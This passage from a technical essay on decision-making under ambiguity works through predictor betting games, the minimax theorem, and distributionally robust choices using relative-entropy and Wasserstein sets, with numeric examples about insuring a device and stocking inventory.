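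The timing of the toss also matters. *Randomize at your own Risk*, which discusses coin tosses in experiments on ambiguity, notes that a coin is a complete hedge only if the uncertainty is resolved before the toss. If the predictor picks its question after seeing the result of the toss, the worst case is −0.475 again. Ingrid must also stick to the result. After heads, she holds an ordinary bet on yes, and she will want to refuse it if she reevaluates it over her whole set.

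A more powerful predictor can punish the buyer for randomising. In one version by Oesterheld and Conitzer, the seller empties both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin, so buying at random costs him about $1. The predictor with two questions can't do this, because it controls only which question it asks.

### Beliefs that depend on the bet

A Bayesian can also refuse to bet without using a set of distributions, if he lets his beliefs depend on his own choice. If Bob knows how the predictor works, his probability of being right, given that he bets, is 1/4. Either bet therefore has an expected value of −0.475, so he refuses. This is the calculation used in evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the world. The buyer in the boxes case should also keep his money under this theory.

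*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* dismisses this way out too quickly, presenting it as the bad option in a dilemma where Bob must either accept an odd causal structure or lose money.

Bob's way of choosing shaped the prediction, and the prediction shaped the question, so his bet and the question are correlated even though neither causes the other. Bob loses money because he assumes they are independent. He would avoid the loss by using a single distribution without that assumption, and he need not believe that his bet changes the answer.

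The drawback is that Bob needs to know how good the predictor is, and Kosoy's point on AXRP about agents that model each other applies to him. In this game he needs only his chance of winning if he bets, which he could estimate from his past losses. In a more complex world he would need to know much more. Ingrid doesn't need that number, but her caution makes her forgo winnings when the predictor is harmless. If it picks questions at random, Bob earns 0.05 a round while Ingrid, without a coin, earns nothing.

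Another reply keeps the causal reasoning but accepts only ratifiable choices, meaning those that still look best to someone who knows he is going to make them. Betting yes fails because Bob would then expect the answer to be no with probability 3/4 and would rather bet no. Refusing also fails, because some bet is always worth at least 0.05. A private coin passes if Bob expects the predictor to ignore the answers when it picks a question. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same pattern with the boxes, and object that a private coin isn't always available. They also consider a buyer who settles his whole plan in advance. He avoids the $0.20 payment on Monday, but he still loses $0.25 on average when he is offered only the boxes.

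They list the worst-case rule as a further repair. Under this rule, Ingrid turns down both sides of a bet, although one side must win. Taking both sides at once would gain her 0.1 for certain, and using the coin to choose a side would gain her half of that on average. The same behaviour appears in financial markets. Dow and Werlang showed in 1992 that an ambiguity-averse trader may neither buy nor sell an asset over a wide range of prices, which no one who maximises expected utility under a single distribution would do. Their result assumes that traders know the price when they trade. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) show in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* that if traders use limit orders instead, their behaviour always matches that of some expected-utility maximiser.

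### The order of moves and the minimax theorem

The bettor's expected payoff can depend on who moves first. Let f(x, P) be the expected payoff of plan x under distribution P. The max-min value is the most she can guarantee if she picks x first and the predictor then picks the P that is worst for her. The min-max value is what she gets if the predictor has to pick P first and she replies with the best x. Max-min can never exceed min-max, because she can do at least as well by choosing x after she sees P.

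| Plans available | Max-min | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bets and refusal | 0 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus private randomisation | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bob's 0.05 is the min-max value. Under every distribution, he has a bet worth at least 0.05, and if the predictor picks its question at random, his best bet is worth exactly 0.05. But the predictor responds to Bob's plan, so he in effect moves first, and with only fixed plans he can guarantee no more than 0.

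John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomisation closes the gap between max-min and min-max in finite games. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) states the result for two finite-dimensional simplices, which here are the sets of all lotteries over finite lists of options. The two values are equal if the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed.

A graph shows why, with the payoff of betting yes on the horizontal axis and the payoff of betting no on the vertical axis. The predictor can set the probability of a yes answer anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, so the possible payoffs form a straight segment from (−0.475, 0.575) to (0.575, −0.475). This segment doesn't overlap the region where both coordinates are below 0.05. Both sets are convex, so a line separates them. The coordinates of each point on that line add up to 0.1, so the line gives the two bets equal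 weight, which corresponds to choosing between them with a fair coin.

With n plans, the segment becomes a convex set of payoff lists in n dimensions. Let v be the min-max value. No list in the set has every entry below v, so a hyperplane separates the set from the region where every entry is below v. The hyperplane's weights cannot be negative, because that region extends downwards without limit. When scaled to add up to 1, the weights define a lottery over plans that earns at least v under every distribution.

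### What each condition does

Sion's theorem covers much more than finite games. It requires both players' sets of choices to be convex and at least one of them to be compact. The payoff must be quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the maximiser's choice when the minimiser's is fixed, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the minimiser's choice when the maximiser's is fixed. Max-min then equals min-max, with suprema and infima replacing any maxima and minima that don't exist.

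A payoff is quasi-concave if the choices that put it above any given level form a convex set, and quasi-convex if the choices that put it below any given level do. Expected payoffs have both properties because they are linear in the probabilities.

Convexity has to hold on both sides. The bettor's side is not convex when only fixed bets are allowed, which causes the gap between 0 and 0.05. The predictor's side is not convex if the probability of yes must be either 1/4 or 3/4. The coin still guarantees 0.05, and no plan guarantees more, but min-max rises to 0.575 because a bettor who knew which probability applied could earn that much. Allowing all mixtures of the two probabilities brings min-max back down to 0.05 and, as before, leaves the worst-case rule's choice unchanged.

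Semicontinuity rules out harmful jumps in the payoff. An upper semicontinuous payoff cannot drop at the limit of a sequence of choices, and a lower semicontinuous one cannot rise there. In Sion's example, each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the minimiser picks 0 and the maximiser picks less than 1/2, or if the minimiser picks 1 and the maximiser picks at least 1/2. Otherwise it is 1. Whoever moves second gets the result he wants, so max-min is 0 and min-max is 1. Both players choose from convex, compact sets, but upper semicontinuity fails because, when the minimiser picks 1, the payoff drops from 1 to 0 as the maximiser's number reaches 1/2.

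Compactness prevents the players from making ever more extreme choices. Suppose each player names a whole number, possibly by lottery, and the bettor wins 1 if her number is higher and nothing otherwise. Whoever moves second can respond to any lottery with a number so large that the other player's is almost never higher. The value is therefore 0 when the bettor moves first (max-min) and 1 when she moves second (min-max), even though the sets of lotteries are convex and the payoff is linear. Capping either player's numbers makes the two values equal again, which illustrates why only one side needs to be compact.

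*A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains that if both players' sets of choices are compact, best choices also exist, because the semicontinuous payoffs attain their extremes. When there are infinitely many outcomes, *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) applies Sion's theorem to the distributions on a compact space. The argument for an agent with an infinite future needs a similar step.

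### Saddle points and least favourable distributions

A saddle point is a plan x* and a distribution P* such that, for every plan x and every distribution P in the set,

f(x, P*) ≤ f(x*, P*) ≤ f(x*, P).

The left inequality means that x* is a best plan for a Bayesian whose distribution is P*, and the right one means that P* is the worst distribution for x*. Statisticians call P* least favourable because the best reply to it earns no more than the best reply to any other distribution in the set. In the two-question game, the bettor's coin and a predictor that picks its question at random form a saddle point with a value of 0.05.

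A least favourable distribution need not make yes and no equally likely. Suppose a correct bet on no pays 2 instead of 1.1. Betting by a fair coin then guarantees only 0.1625, because the predictor can make yes the right answer three quarters of the time. The best plan bets yes with probability 10/17 and earns 4/17, or about 0.235, whatever the predictor does. Under the least favourable distribution, the answer to the question asked is yes with probability 10/17, which makes the two bets equally good.

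Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for any decision procedure, there is one that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well whatever the truth is. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concluded that someone who follows Wald's approach, including his minimax rule, always chooses as if she were maximising expected utility under a single distribution. Her preferences may still differ from a Bayesian's, but an observer can't tell from her choice alone.

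The least favourable distribution moved from 1/2 to 10/17 because the prize changed, though nobody learned anything about the questions or the predictor. It comes out of the worst-case calculation and depends on the stakes, so she could not have started with it as a prior belief and carried it from one decision to the next.

A Bayesian who takes the least favourable distribution as a prior also has no reason to prefer the robust plan, which is to bet by coin flip. In the original game, always betting yes earns 0.05 under that distribution, the same as the coin. The Bayesian is therefore indifferent and may break the tie by alphabetical order, as Oesterheld and Conitzer remark of causal buyers. But the coin guarantees 0.05 against every predictor, while always betting yes can lose 0.475.

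Without private randomisation, the concession no longer holds. Refusing is then Ingrid's best worst-case choice, but it is not optimal under any distribution in her set, because under each one some bet is worth at least 0.05. The same was true of the ticket with a known 25% chance when the chooser could not randomise between the black and yellow tickets. A bettor whose every move the predictor can foresee cannot randomise in this way, and refusing is not optimal for her under any prior that ignores her own bet.

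## A guarantee against failure: sets defined by relative entropy

In the earlier examples, the description of the urn or the predictor fixed the set of distributions. More often, a decision-maker starts with an estimate she doesn't fully trust and has to build a set around it. Suppose a device fails with estimated probability 0.1, a failure costs 100, and a guarantee that covers the whole cost sells for 15. Under the estimate, going without the guarantee costs 10 on average, so she should not buy it, but she should if the true probability is above 0.15.

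The estimate is the reference distribution P. Relative entropy measures how far another distribution Q departs from it:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(ω) log[Q(ω)/P(ω)],

with natural logarithms here and below. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of Q to P when Q is true. It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. Swapping Q and P changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. It is convex in Q, and the distributions with D(Q‖P) ≤ r form a credal set of radius r around the estimate.

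For the device, Q is just a failure probability q, and

D = q log(q/0.1) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/0.9].

A radius of 0.05 allows q to lie anywhere from about 0.021 to 0.207. At the upper end, going without the guarantee costs 20.7 on average, so buying is the better choice under the worst-case rule. The choice switches from not buying to buying at a radius of about 0.012, where q = 0.15 enters the set.

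### From a search over distributions to a search over one number

With two outcomes, we can find the worst distribution by trial. With thousands we need a better method, and one inequality provides it. Take any bounded function f of the outcome, multiply each probability P(ω) by exp f(ω), and rescale so that the total is 1. Call the result P_f. Writing out the logarithms gives

D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖P_f) = E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp f].

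Relative entropy is never negative, so D(Q‖P) is at least as large as the right-hand side, and the two are equal when Q = P_f. Choosing f = log(Q/P) makes P_f equal to Q. (If Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows, this f is unbounded, but bounded functions come as close as we like.) Therefore

D(Q‖P) = sup over f of { E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp f] }.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula of 1983. To apply it to a loss L, set f = L/θ for some number θ > 0. Every Q within radius r then satisfies

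E_Q[L] ≤ θ log E_P[exp(L/θ)] + θr.

Each θ > 0 gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound is exact when the reweighted distribution P_f has a relative entropy of exactly r, because P_f then belongs to the set and its expected loss equals the bound. So the worst-case loss is the minimum of these bounds over θ, which is the dual formula. The formula gives these values for the device at r = 0.05.

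| θ | θ log E_P[exp(L/θ)] | θr | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7 | 2.5 | 27.2 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 5.0 | 20.9 |
| 117.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| 150 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 21.1 |
| 500 | 10.9 | 25.0 | 35.9 |

The minimum is 20.7, at θ of about 117. The worst distribution reweights the outcomes in proportion to exp(L/θ). Failure gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(100/117.3) = 0.2345, and no failure keeps its weight of 0.9. Dividing by the total of 1.1345 gives a failure probability of 0.207. If the device could also have a minor fault costing 50, the same θ would multiply that fault's weight by 1.53, compared with 2.35 for a full failure.

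As θ falls towards zero, the reweighting shifts all the probability to the largest loss. For the device, the distribution that makes failure certain has a relative entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. With a radius of at least this size, the worst case is a loss of 100, and the bound reaches 100 only in the limit as θ goes to zero.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), which applies the same set to fine-tuning language models, derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier equals θ and is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius. So near r = 0.05, raising the radius by 0.01 adds roughly 1.2 to the worst-case loss.

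If the loss has a normal distribution under P, the minimum has a simple form, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits to Hu and Hong:

worst-case loss = mean + √(2r) × standard deviation.

The worst distribution is again normal, with a higher mean and the same standard deviation. The device's loss is far from normal, but with its mean of 10 and standard deviation of 30, the formula gives 19.5, close to the exact 20.7.

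### A fixed radius or a fixed price

Instead of limiting the departure from the estimate, the decision-maker can put a price on it. She imagines an adversary who may choose any Q but pays θ for each unit of relative entropy. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the most that the adversary can gain is

max over Q of { E_Q[L] − θ D(Q‖P) } = θ log E_P[exp(L/θ)].

This is the second column of the table above. A high θ means she trusts the estimate, and an infinite θ gives the ordinary expected loss.

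Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought both versions into economics from control theory, where engineers had designed controllers to withstand errors in their models. They call the version that limits relative entropy to a fixed radius "constraint preferences" and the version that penalizes it "multiplier preferences". *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) sets out several games between a decision-maker and an adversary of this kind, and relates them to the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

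The two versions can lead to different decisions, even though a Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a penalty. For the device, the radius of 0.05 led to θ = 117.3 and to buying the guarantee. But a decision-maker who uses 117.3 as a fixed penalty values going without the guarantee at a loss of 14.8. The guarantee costs 15 under every distribution, so she doesn't buy it. She would buy only at a θ below about 113.6.

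The two versions disagree at θ = 117.3 because each option has its own multiplier, and 117.3 is the multiplier for going without the guarantee, the option that the fixed-radius rule rejects. The guarantee costs the same whether or not the device fails, so its bound is 15 + θr, which is smallest as θ goes to zero. The two versions agree when θ is near zero. In general, the best option for a given radius is also best for a fixed θ if θ is the chosen option's multiplier.

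The converse needs a convex range of choices, as in the minimax theorem. Suppose the buyer can cover any share of the loss at a proportional price. With θ = 117.3, she covers about 46% of it, because at that share the adversary's best choice of failure probability is 0.15 and further cover is worth its price. That probability has a relative entropy of 0.012. A buyer whose radius is fixed at 0.012 finds all shares equally good, including 46%, so the two versions are consistent. She would buy no cover at any smaller radius and cover the whole loss at any larger one.

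The size of the stakes also separates them. Here are three devices that differ only in scale.

| Loss on failure | Price of guarantee | Worst-case loss, r = 0.05 | Penalised loss, θ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.07: buy | 1.05: don't buy |
| 100 | 15 | 20.7: buy | 15.9: buy |
| 1,000 | 150 | 207: buy | 770: buy |

With a fixed radius, the recommended decision is the same at every scale of loss, whereas a fixed penalty θ gives almost no protection against small losses and a great deal of protection against large ones. In the last row, the buyer would pay up to 770 to avoid an expected loss of 100, because the adversary accepts the penalty for making failure nearly certain. Whether this is a fault depends on the problem, since many people want more caution when more is at stake. But a θ chosen for one problem cannot be carried over to another without checking the units.

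Fixing the multiplier on relative entropy is popular largely because it is convenient. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) points out that fixing the radius instead requires solving for a new multiplier for every candidate under comparison. Avoiding this step saves a lot of computation in problems with many steps and many possible actions.

### What the penalty assumes about preferences

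Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini gave axioms in 2006 for variational preferences, a family that contains both versions. An act's value is the minimum over Q of its expected utility under Q plus a penalty c(Q). If the penalty is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it, this is the worst-case rule. If c(Q) = θD(Q‖P), it is the multiplier version. The axioms keep most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's but weaken certainty independence. Suppose someone prefers one mixture to another, and both contain the same constant in the same proportion. Replacing that constant with a different one must not change her preference, but changing the proportion may. A larger proportion of the constant shrinks the stakes, which is why the penalised buyer can insure the large device and leave the small one uninsured.

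Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that adding Savage's sure-thing principle singles out relative entropy within this family, provided at least three disjoint events matter to the person. Roughly, the sure-thing principle and the other axioms imply that the person averages some function φ of utility under a single distribution. The variational axioms imply that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes a ranking. The only increasing, concave functions compatible with both conditions are the linear one and −exp(−u/θ), and the Donsker–Varadhan formula turns the second into the relative-entropy penalty.

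A buyer who fully trusts the 0.1 estimate but has exponential utility, and so dislikes large losses, makes exactly the same choices about devices as a buyer who is indifferent to risk but doubts the estimate. This weakens the usual description of multiplier preferences as fear of a wrong model. Telling the two buyers apart requires a second kind of bet, with odds that nobody doubts.

Strzalecki uses a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem for this. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 in unknown proportion. Someone with multiplier preferences and an even reference distribution prefers to bet on the known urn, and the gap between her valuations determines θ. For example, if utility is linear in money, a bet on the known urn that pays 100 if she wins is worth 50 to her. At θ = 117.3, the same bet on the unknown urn is worth 39.7.

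Multiplier preferences cannot reproduce Ellsberg's choices in the three-color urn if the states are the colors, because those choices violate the sure-thing principle, which multiplier preferences satisfy. They can reproduce the choices if the states are the possible compositions of the urn and each bet is a lottery with known odds once the composition is fixed. So whether multiplier preferences count as a model of ambiguity aversion depends on which probabilities the modeler treats as known.

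### Other ways to measure the departure

If the set instead contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.05, the worst one moves probability 0.05 from the lowest losses to the highest. This raises the device's failure probability to 0.15 and makes the worst-case loss exactly 15, so the buyer is indifferent between buying the guarantee and going without it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* relates this set to Peter Huber's contamination model, in which a small fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source.

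Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy. A relative entropy of 0.05 therefore keeps every probability within 0.158 of its reference value, which would allow the device a failure probability of up to 0.258. The true maximum is only 0.207 because the inequality is nearly exact only for events with a reference probability close to one half. For rarer events, the same relative entropy allows smaller absolute changes but larger proportional ones.

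| Reference probability | Highest probability, relative entropy 0.05 | Highest probability, total variation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.207 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

So which set is more cautious at the same radius depends on how likely the bad event is to begin with.

Both measures are f-divergences, which have the form E_P[φ(Q/P)] for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. (This φ is unrelated to the utility function above.) Relative entropy uses φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, and total variation uses |s − 1|/2. The function (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, for which the worst-case loss is at most the mean plus √r standard deviations. With r = 0.05, the device's worst-case loss is 16.7.

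The general dual formula, for distributions that give no probability to outcomes that P excludes, uses two numbers:

worst-case loss = inf over λ > 0 and η of { η + λr + λ E_P[φ*((L − η)/λ)] },

where φ*(t) is the largest value of st − φ(s) over s ≥ 0. The number λ is the price of divergence, and η enforces the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Once both are fixed, the adversary can choose the ratio s = Q/P separately at each outcome, which produces the term with φ*. For relative entropy, φ*(t) = exp(t) − 1. The best η is then λ log E_P[exp(L/λ)], and substituting it gives back the formula with a single θ. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) uses the general formula in a model of people who find it costly to pay attention, and obtains exponential reweighting as the special case for relative entropy.

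### How large a radius?

The decision to buy depended on a radius of 0.05, which was chosen arbitrarily. If the 0.1 is a frequency in a sample, we can derive a radius from the sample size. Suppose a tenth of n tested devices failed. A likelihood-ratio test rejects a candidate failure probability q if the data are much less likely under q than under the observed frequency. Twice the log of the ratio of these likelihoods equals 2n D(P‖Q), and in large samples it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when q is true. Keeping every q that passes the test therefore gives a radius of 1.92/n. A radius of 0.05 corresponds to about 38 devices. With 380 devices, the radius is 0.005 and the worst-case loss is 13.3, so the guarantee is no longer worth 15. It stops being worth 15 at about 176 devices.

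This calibration reverses the divergence by averaging the log ratio under the reference instead of under the alternative. At a radius of 0.05, the reversed set allows a failure probability of up to 0.220, compared with 0.207 for the original set. The difference matters more for rare events.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, motivates a radius by the promise it supports. If the set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ, then the chosen action does worse on average than its worst-case value with probability at most δ. An unadjusted average gives no such protection, since in large samples it is too optimistic about half the time. For total variation with k possible outcomes, he gives the radius

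√{ [k log 2 + log(1/δ)] / (2n) }.

With two outcomes and δ = 0.05, it takes about 876 devices to bring this down to 0.05, the point at which the buyer is indifferent. The likelihood-ratio test needed 176. More devices are needed here because the guarantee holds at any sample size and for any true failure rate, while the test relies on a large-sample approximation. Simeone also reports that relative entropy is asymptotically the least conservative choice among sets that control this kind of disappointment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* states that result for the reversed divergence, so the result doesn't justify the set used at the start of this example.

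Economists often can't count failures in a sample like this, because their reference is a model of a whole economy. Instead, they ask how hard it would be to tell the worst-case model from the reference. The undated paper *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment* uses relative entropy to define a set of models that are difficult to distinguish statistically from the one the decision-maker trusts. Someone who chooses whichever of the two models makes the data more likely could pick the worst-case model when the reference is true, or the reference when the worst-case model is true. The average of the rates of these two mistakes, called the detection-error probability, measures how hard the models are to tell apart. It is 1/2 if the data don't help distinguish them, and it falls towards zero as evidence accumulates.

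For the device, the models are failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.207. With 40 tested devices, the comparison favours 0.207 when six or more fail. That happens 21% of the time if the true probability is 0.1, while five or fewer fail 14% of the time if it is 0.207. The detection-error probability is therefore about 17%. With 10 devices it is 31%, and with 100 it is about 7%. A decision-maker who wants to guard against every model with a detection-error probability of at least 10% should keep 0.207 in her set after 40 tests and drop it after 100.

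Relative entropy suits this purpose because it adds up over independent observations. If the worst-case model is true, each device adds 0.05 on average to the log-likelihood ratio against the reference. After 40 devices the average total is 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. Strzalecki calls the detection-error method heuristic and offers his measurement of θ from people's choices between bets as a complement. We can use detection errors to identify which models the data have not yet ruled out, but we cannot calculate how much error is tolerable. Strzalecki's measurement shows how cautious a person is, but not whether that caution fits the evidence.

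Relative entropy adds up across independent devices, so the number of devices the radius covers also matters. A total of 0.05 spread evenly over 40 devices allows only 0.00125 for each. Over an endless sequence of independent devices, the total relative entropy between failure rates of 0.1 and 0.207 is infinite, so no finite radius around the first model contains the second. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that, for infinite horizons, Hansen and Sargent use a discounted version, which weights the relative entropy of the history up to period t by (1 − β)βᵗ for a discount factor β below 1. With β = 0.95, two models that differ by 0.05 in each period have a discounted relative entropy of 1.

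### Outcomes that the reference rules out

The last row of the table of probabilities shows the main weakness of these sets. If the reference distribution P gives an event probability zero and Q does not, the ratio Q/P is infinite there, and so is D(Q‖P). So whatever the set's radius, any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under every distribution in the set.

Suppose that 20 devices were tested and none failed. If the reference is the observed failure frequency of zero, the worst-case failure probability is also zero, however large the radius, and the buyer would refuse the guarantee even at a price of 1. The same problem arises with severity. If the costliest failure on record cost 100, the distributions in a set built around the record can make failures of 100 more likely, but none of them can give a positive probability to a failure that costs 1,000.

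One repair is to change the reference distribution. Laplace's rule turns zero failures in 20 into a failure probability of 1/22, and a set of radius 0.05 around that reference gives a worst-case loss of about 12.5. The guarantee is still too expensive at 15 but would be worth buying at 12. This repair works when somebody can list the missing outcomes and give each a probability, but the set was meant to make the decision depend less on such judgements.

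Another option is to change the divergence. The reversed version, D(P‖Q), stays finite when Q adds new outcomes. At a radius of 0.05, it allows a never-observed failure a probability of up to 0.049, and total variation allows 0.05. But neither accounts for how far a new outcome lies from those on record, so a cost of 101 and a cost of a million are equally admissible, and the worst case puts the added probability on the most extreme outcome the decision-maker lists. A transport distance also lets probability move to unseen outcomes, but moving it further uses up more of the radius.

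## Decisions from a small sample: sets defined by transport distance

A seller has recorded demand on five days: 6, 8, 9, 12 and 15 units. She buys stock at 1 a unit, sells it at 4, and throws away what is left at the end of the day. Each unsold unit costs her 1, and each unit that she could have sold but didn't have costs her 3 in lost profit. If she stocks x and demand is d, her stock cost is

L(x, d) = max(x − d, 0) + 3 max(d − x, 0).

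If tomorrow's demand were equally likely to be any of the five recorded values, she should stock 12, at an average cost of 4.4. Another unit is worth stocking only if its chance of selling is above 1/4, and a thirteenth would have sold on just one of the five days.

But demand can surely take other values. The distributions in a set defined by relative entropy around these records can only reweight the five numbers, so none of them gives any probability to a demand of 13. A transport distance (also called a Wasserstein distance) instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

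### Moving probability

A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of a pair (d, d′) in which d has distribution P and d′ has distribution Q. It works as a moving plan, because the probability it gives to a pair is the amount that travels from d to d′. The transport distance is the average journey under the best plan:

W(P, Q) = min over couplings of E|d − d′|.

Suppose demand is 10 or 20 with equal probability under P, and 12 or 24 with equal probability under Q. Let t be the probability that travels from 10 to 12. Then 1/2 − t must travel from 10 to 24, the same amount from 20 to 12, and t from 20 to 24. The average journey is

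2t + 14(1/2 − t) + 8(1/2 − t) + 4t = 11 − 16t.

It is shortest when t = 1/2, so the distance is 3. P and Q have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and the relative entropy is infinite.

A ball of radius r around the five records contains every distribution within transport distance r of them. With r = 1, the ball includes the distribution formed by moving the record of 15 to 20, which shifts a fifth of the probability by 5. It also includes the distribution formed by moving a hundredth of the probability from 15 to 115, so extreme demands are possible, but only with small probabilities.

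*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) uses a photograph to show why it matters how far probability has to move. A camera that loses contrast records a histogram of grey levels slightly narrower than the true one. The relative entropy from the recorded histogram is 5.05 for the true histogram and 2.33 for that of a picture too dark to make out. Any relative-entropy ball around the recorded histogram that is large enough to contain the true one therefore also contains the dark one. Under transport distance, the true histogram is closer to the recorded one, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

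### The same distance as a difference in expectations

Leonid Kantorovich and Gennady Rubinstein found a second formula for the distance:

W(P, Q) = sup over f of { E_Q[f] − E_P[f] },

where f ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. In the example above, f(d) = d gives 18 − 15 = 3, which matches the best moving plan.

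One direction of the proof is short. For any 1-Lipschitz function f and any coupling of P and Q, E_Q[f] − E_P[f] is the average of f(d′) − f(d), and each of these differences is at most |d − d′|. So E_Q[f] − E_P[f] is at most the average distance moved under the coupling.

The other direction uses linear programming. With finitely many outcomes, the search for the best plan is a linear program, and its dual has the same value. In the dual problem, a haulier buys probability at d for a price u(d) and sells it at d′ for a price v(d′). His margin v(d′) − u(d) can't exceed |d − d′| for any pair, and he maximises E_Q[v] − E_P[u]. We can replace his two price lists with a single function,

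f(t) = min over d of { u(d) + |d − t| }.

This f is 1-Lipschitz because it is a minimum of 1-Lipschitz functions. It is at least v wherever he sells because his margin is limited, and at most u wherever he buys because t = d is one of the options. Using f for both lists therefore earns at least as much as using u and v. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) note in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that the original proof covered distributions with bounded support and that Cédric Villani later proved the result for unbounded support.

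The seller's stock cost changes by at most 3 for each unit change in demand, so the formula implies that moving to a distribution at distance r changes her expected cost by at most 3r.

### The worst case over a ball

For a loss L and N records d₁, …, d_N, the dual formula is

worst-case loss = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over d of [ L(d) − λ|d − dᵢ| ] }.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance. An adversary moves the probability 1/N on each record to wherever the extra loss most exceeds the penalty for the move. For a fixed λ, the adversary can treat each record separately, so a search over all distributions becomes N small searches and the choice of one number, λ.

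To see that every λ gives an upper bound, take any Q in the ball and its best moving plan. The plan's average distance is at most r, so the expected loss under Q is at most λr plus the average of L(d′) − λ|d − d′|. Replacing each term with its supremum gives the formula and can only increase the bound. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case expected loss by building distributions in the ball whose expected losses approach it. If a worst-case distribution exists, one can be built by moving each record to a point that attains its supremum at the λ that minimizes the bound. One record may have to be split between two such points to use up the radius exactly, so this distribution has at most N + 1 outcomes.

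Three groups proved the formula under different conditions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that the records lie in a closed, convex region of ordinary space and that the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. They turn the problem into a finite convex program, which is a linear program for piecewise-linear losses and suitable norms. Gao and Kleywegt allow any complete, separable metric space, any reference distribution and any upper semicontinuous loss. They also cover distances of any order p ≥ 1, which take the p-th root of the average p-th power of the journey's length. The distance used so far has order 1. Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy, in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), replace the distance with any nonnegative, lower semicontinuous cost, which may be higher for moving up than for moving down. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced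 Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the duality to several transport costs at once, each with its own limit.

### Regression with a penalty

Suppose the seller predicts demand y from a list of features z, such as temperature and rainfall, using the forecast β·z. She measures her error as |y − β·z| and worries that the features are unreliable, so the adversary may move z at a cost of ‖z − z′‖ but may not touch y. If λ is smaller than the steepest slope of the error in z, he gains without limit by moving a record far enough. If λ is at least that slope, he gains nothing by moving it. The best price is the slope itself, and

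worst-case error = average error + r‖β‖∗,

where the dual norm ‖β‖∗ is the largest value of β·z over all z of length 1 or less. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is the length of β. If the length of a move is its largest change in any one feature, ‖β‖∗ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is the penalty in the lasso, a standard method of regression.

For example, with temperature as the only feature, suppose a coefficient of 2 gives an average error of 1.0 and a coefficient of 0.5 gives 1.4. At r = 0.3 the worst-case errors are 1.6 and 1.55, so the seller should prefer the flatter forecast, with coefficient 0.5. Statisticians add such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its sample. Here the ball's radius r sets the size of the penalty, and it is the average error in the features that the forecast should withstand.

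Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the general version for convex losses. If the data can take any value in the whole space, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus r times the loss's greatest steepness. If the data are restricted to part of the space, this sum is only an upper bound. Squared error has no greatest steepness, so its worst case over an order-1 ball is infinite. Moving probability r/ρ by a distance ρ uses up the whole radius but can add about rρ to the expected loss, and ρ can be arbitrarily large. Over an order-2 ball the worst case is finite, and its square root is the square root of the average squared error plus r‖β‖∗.

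### When the radius does not change the decision

The same result doesn't help the seller. Her stock cost rises by 3 for each unit of demand above x, whatever x is. If demand can be arbitrarily high, the worst-case cost of every stock level is its average cost plus 3r, so she stocks 12 at any radius. At x = 12, the adversary moves the record of 15 up by 5r. At x = 20, no record lies above the stock level, so he can only approach an increase of 3r by moving a tiny probability very far, and never reach it, so no worst-case distribution exists.

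Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit this observation to Vishal Gupta and suggest that it may explain why plain averages do surprisingly well in such problems. Byeon (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls*, considers it a defect of order-1 balls.

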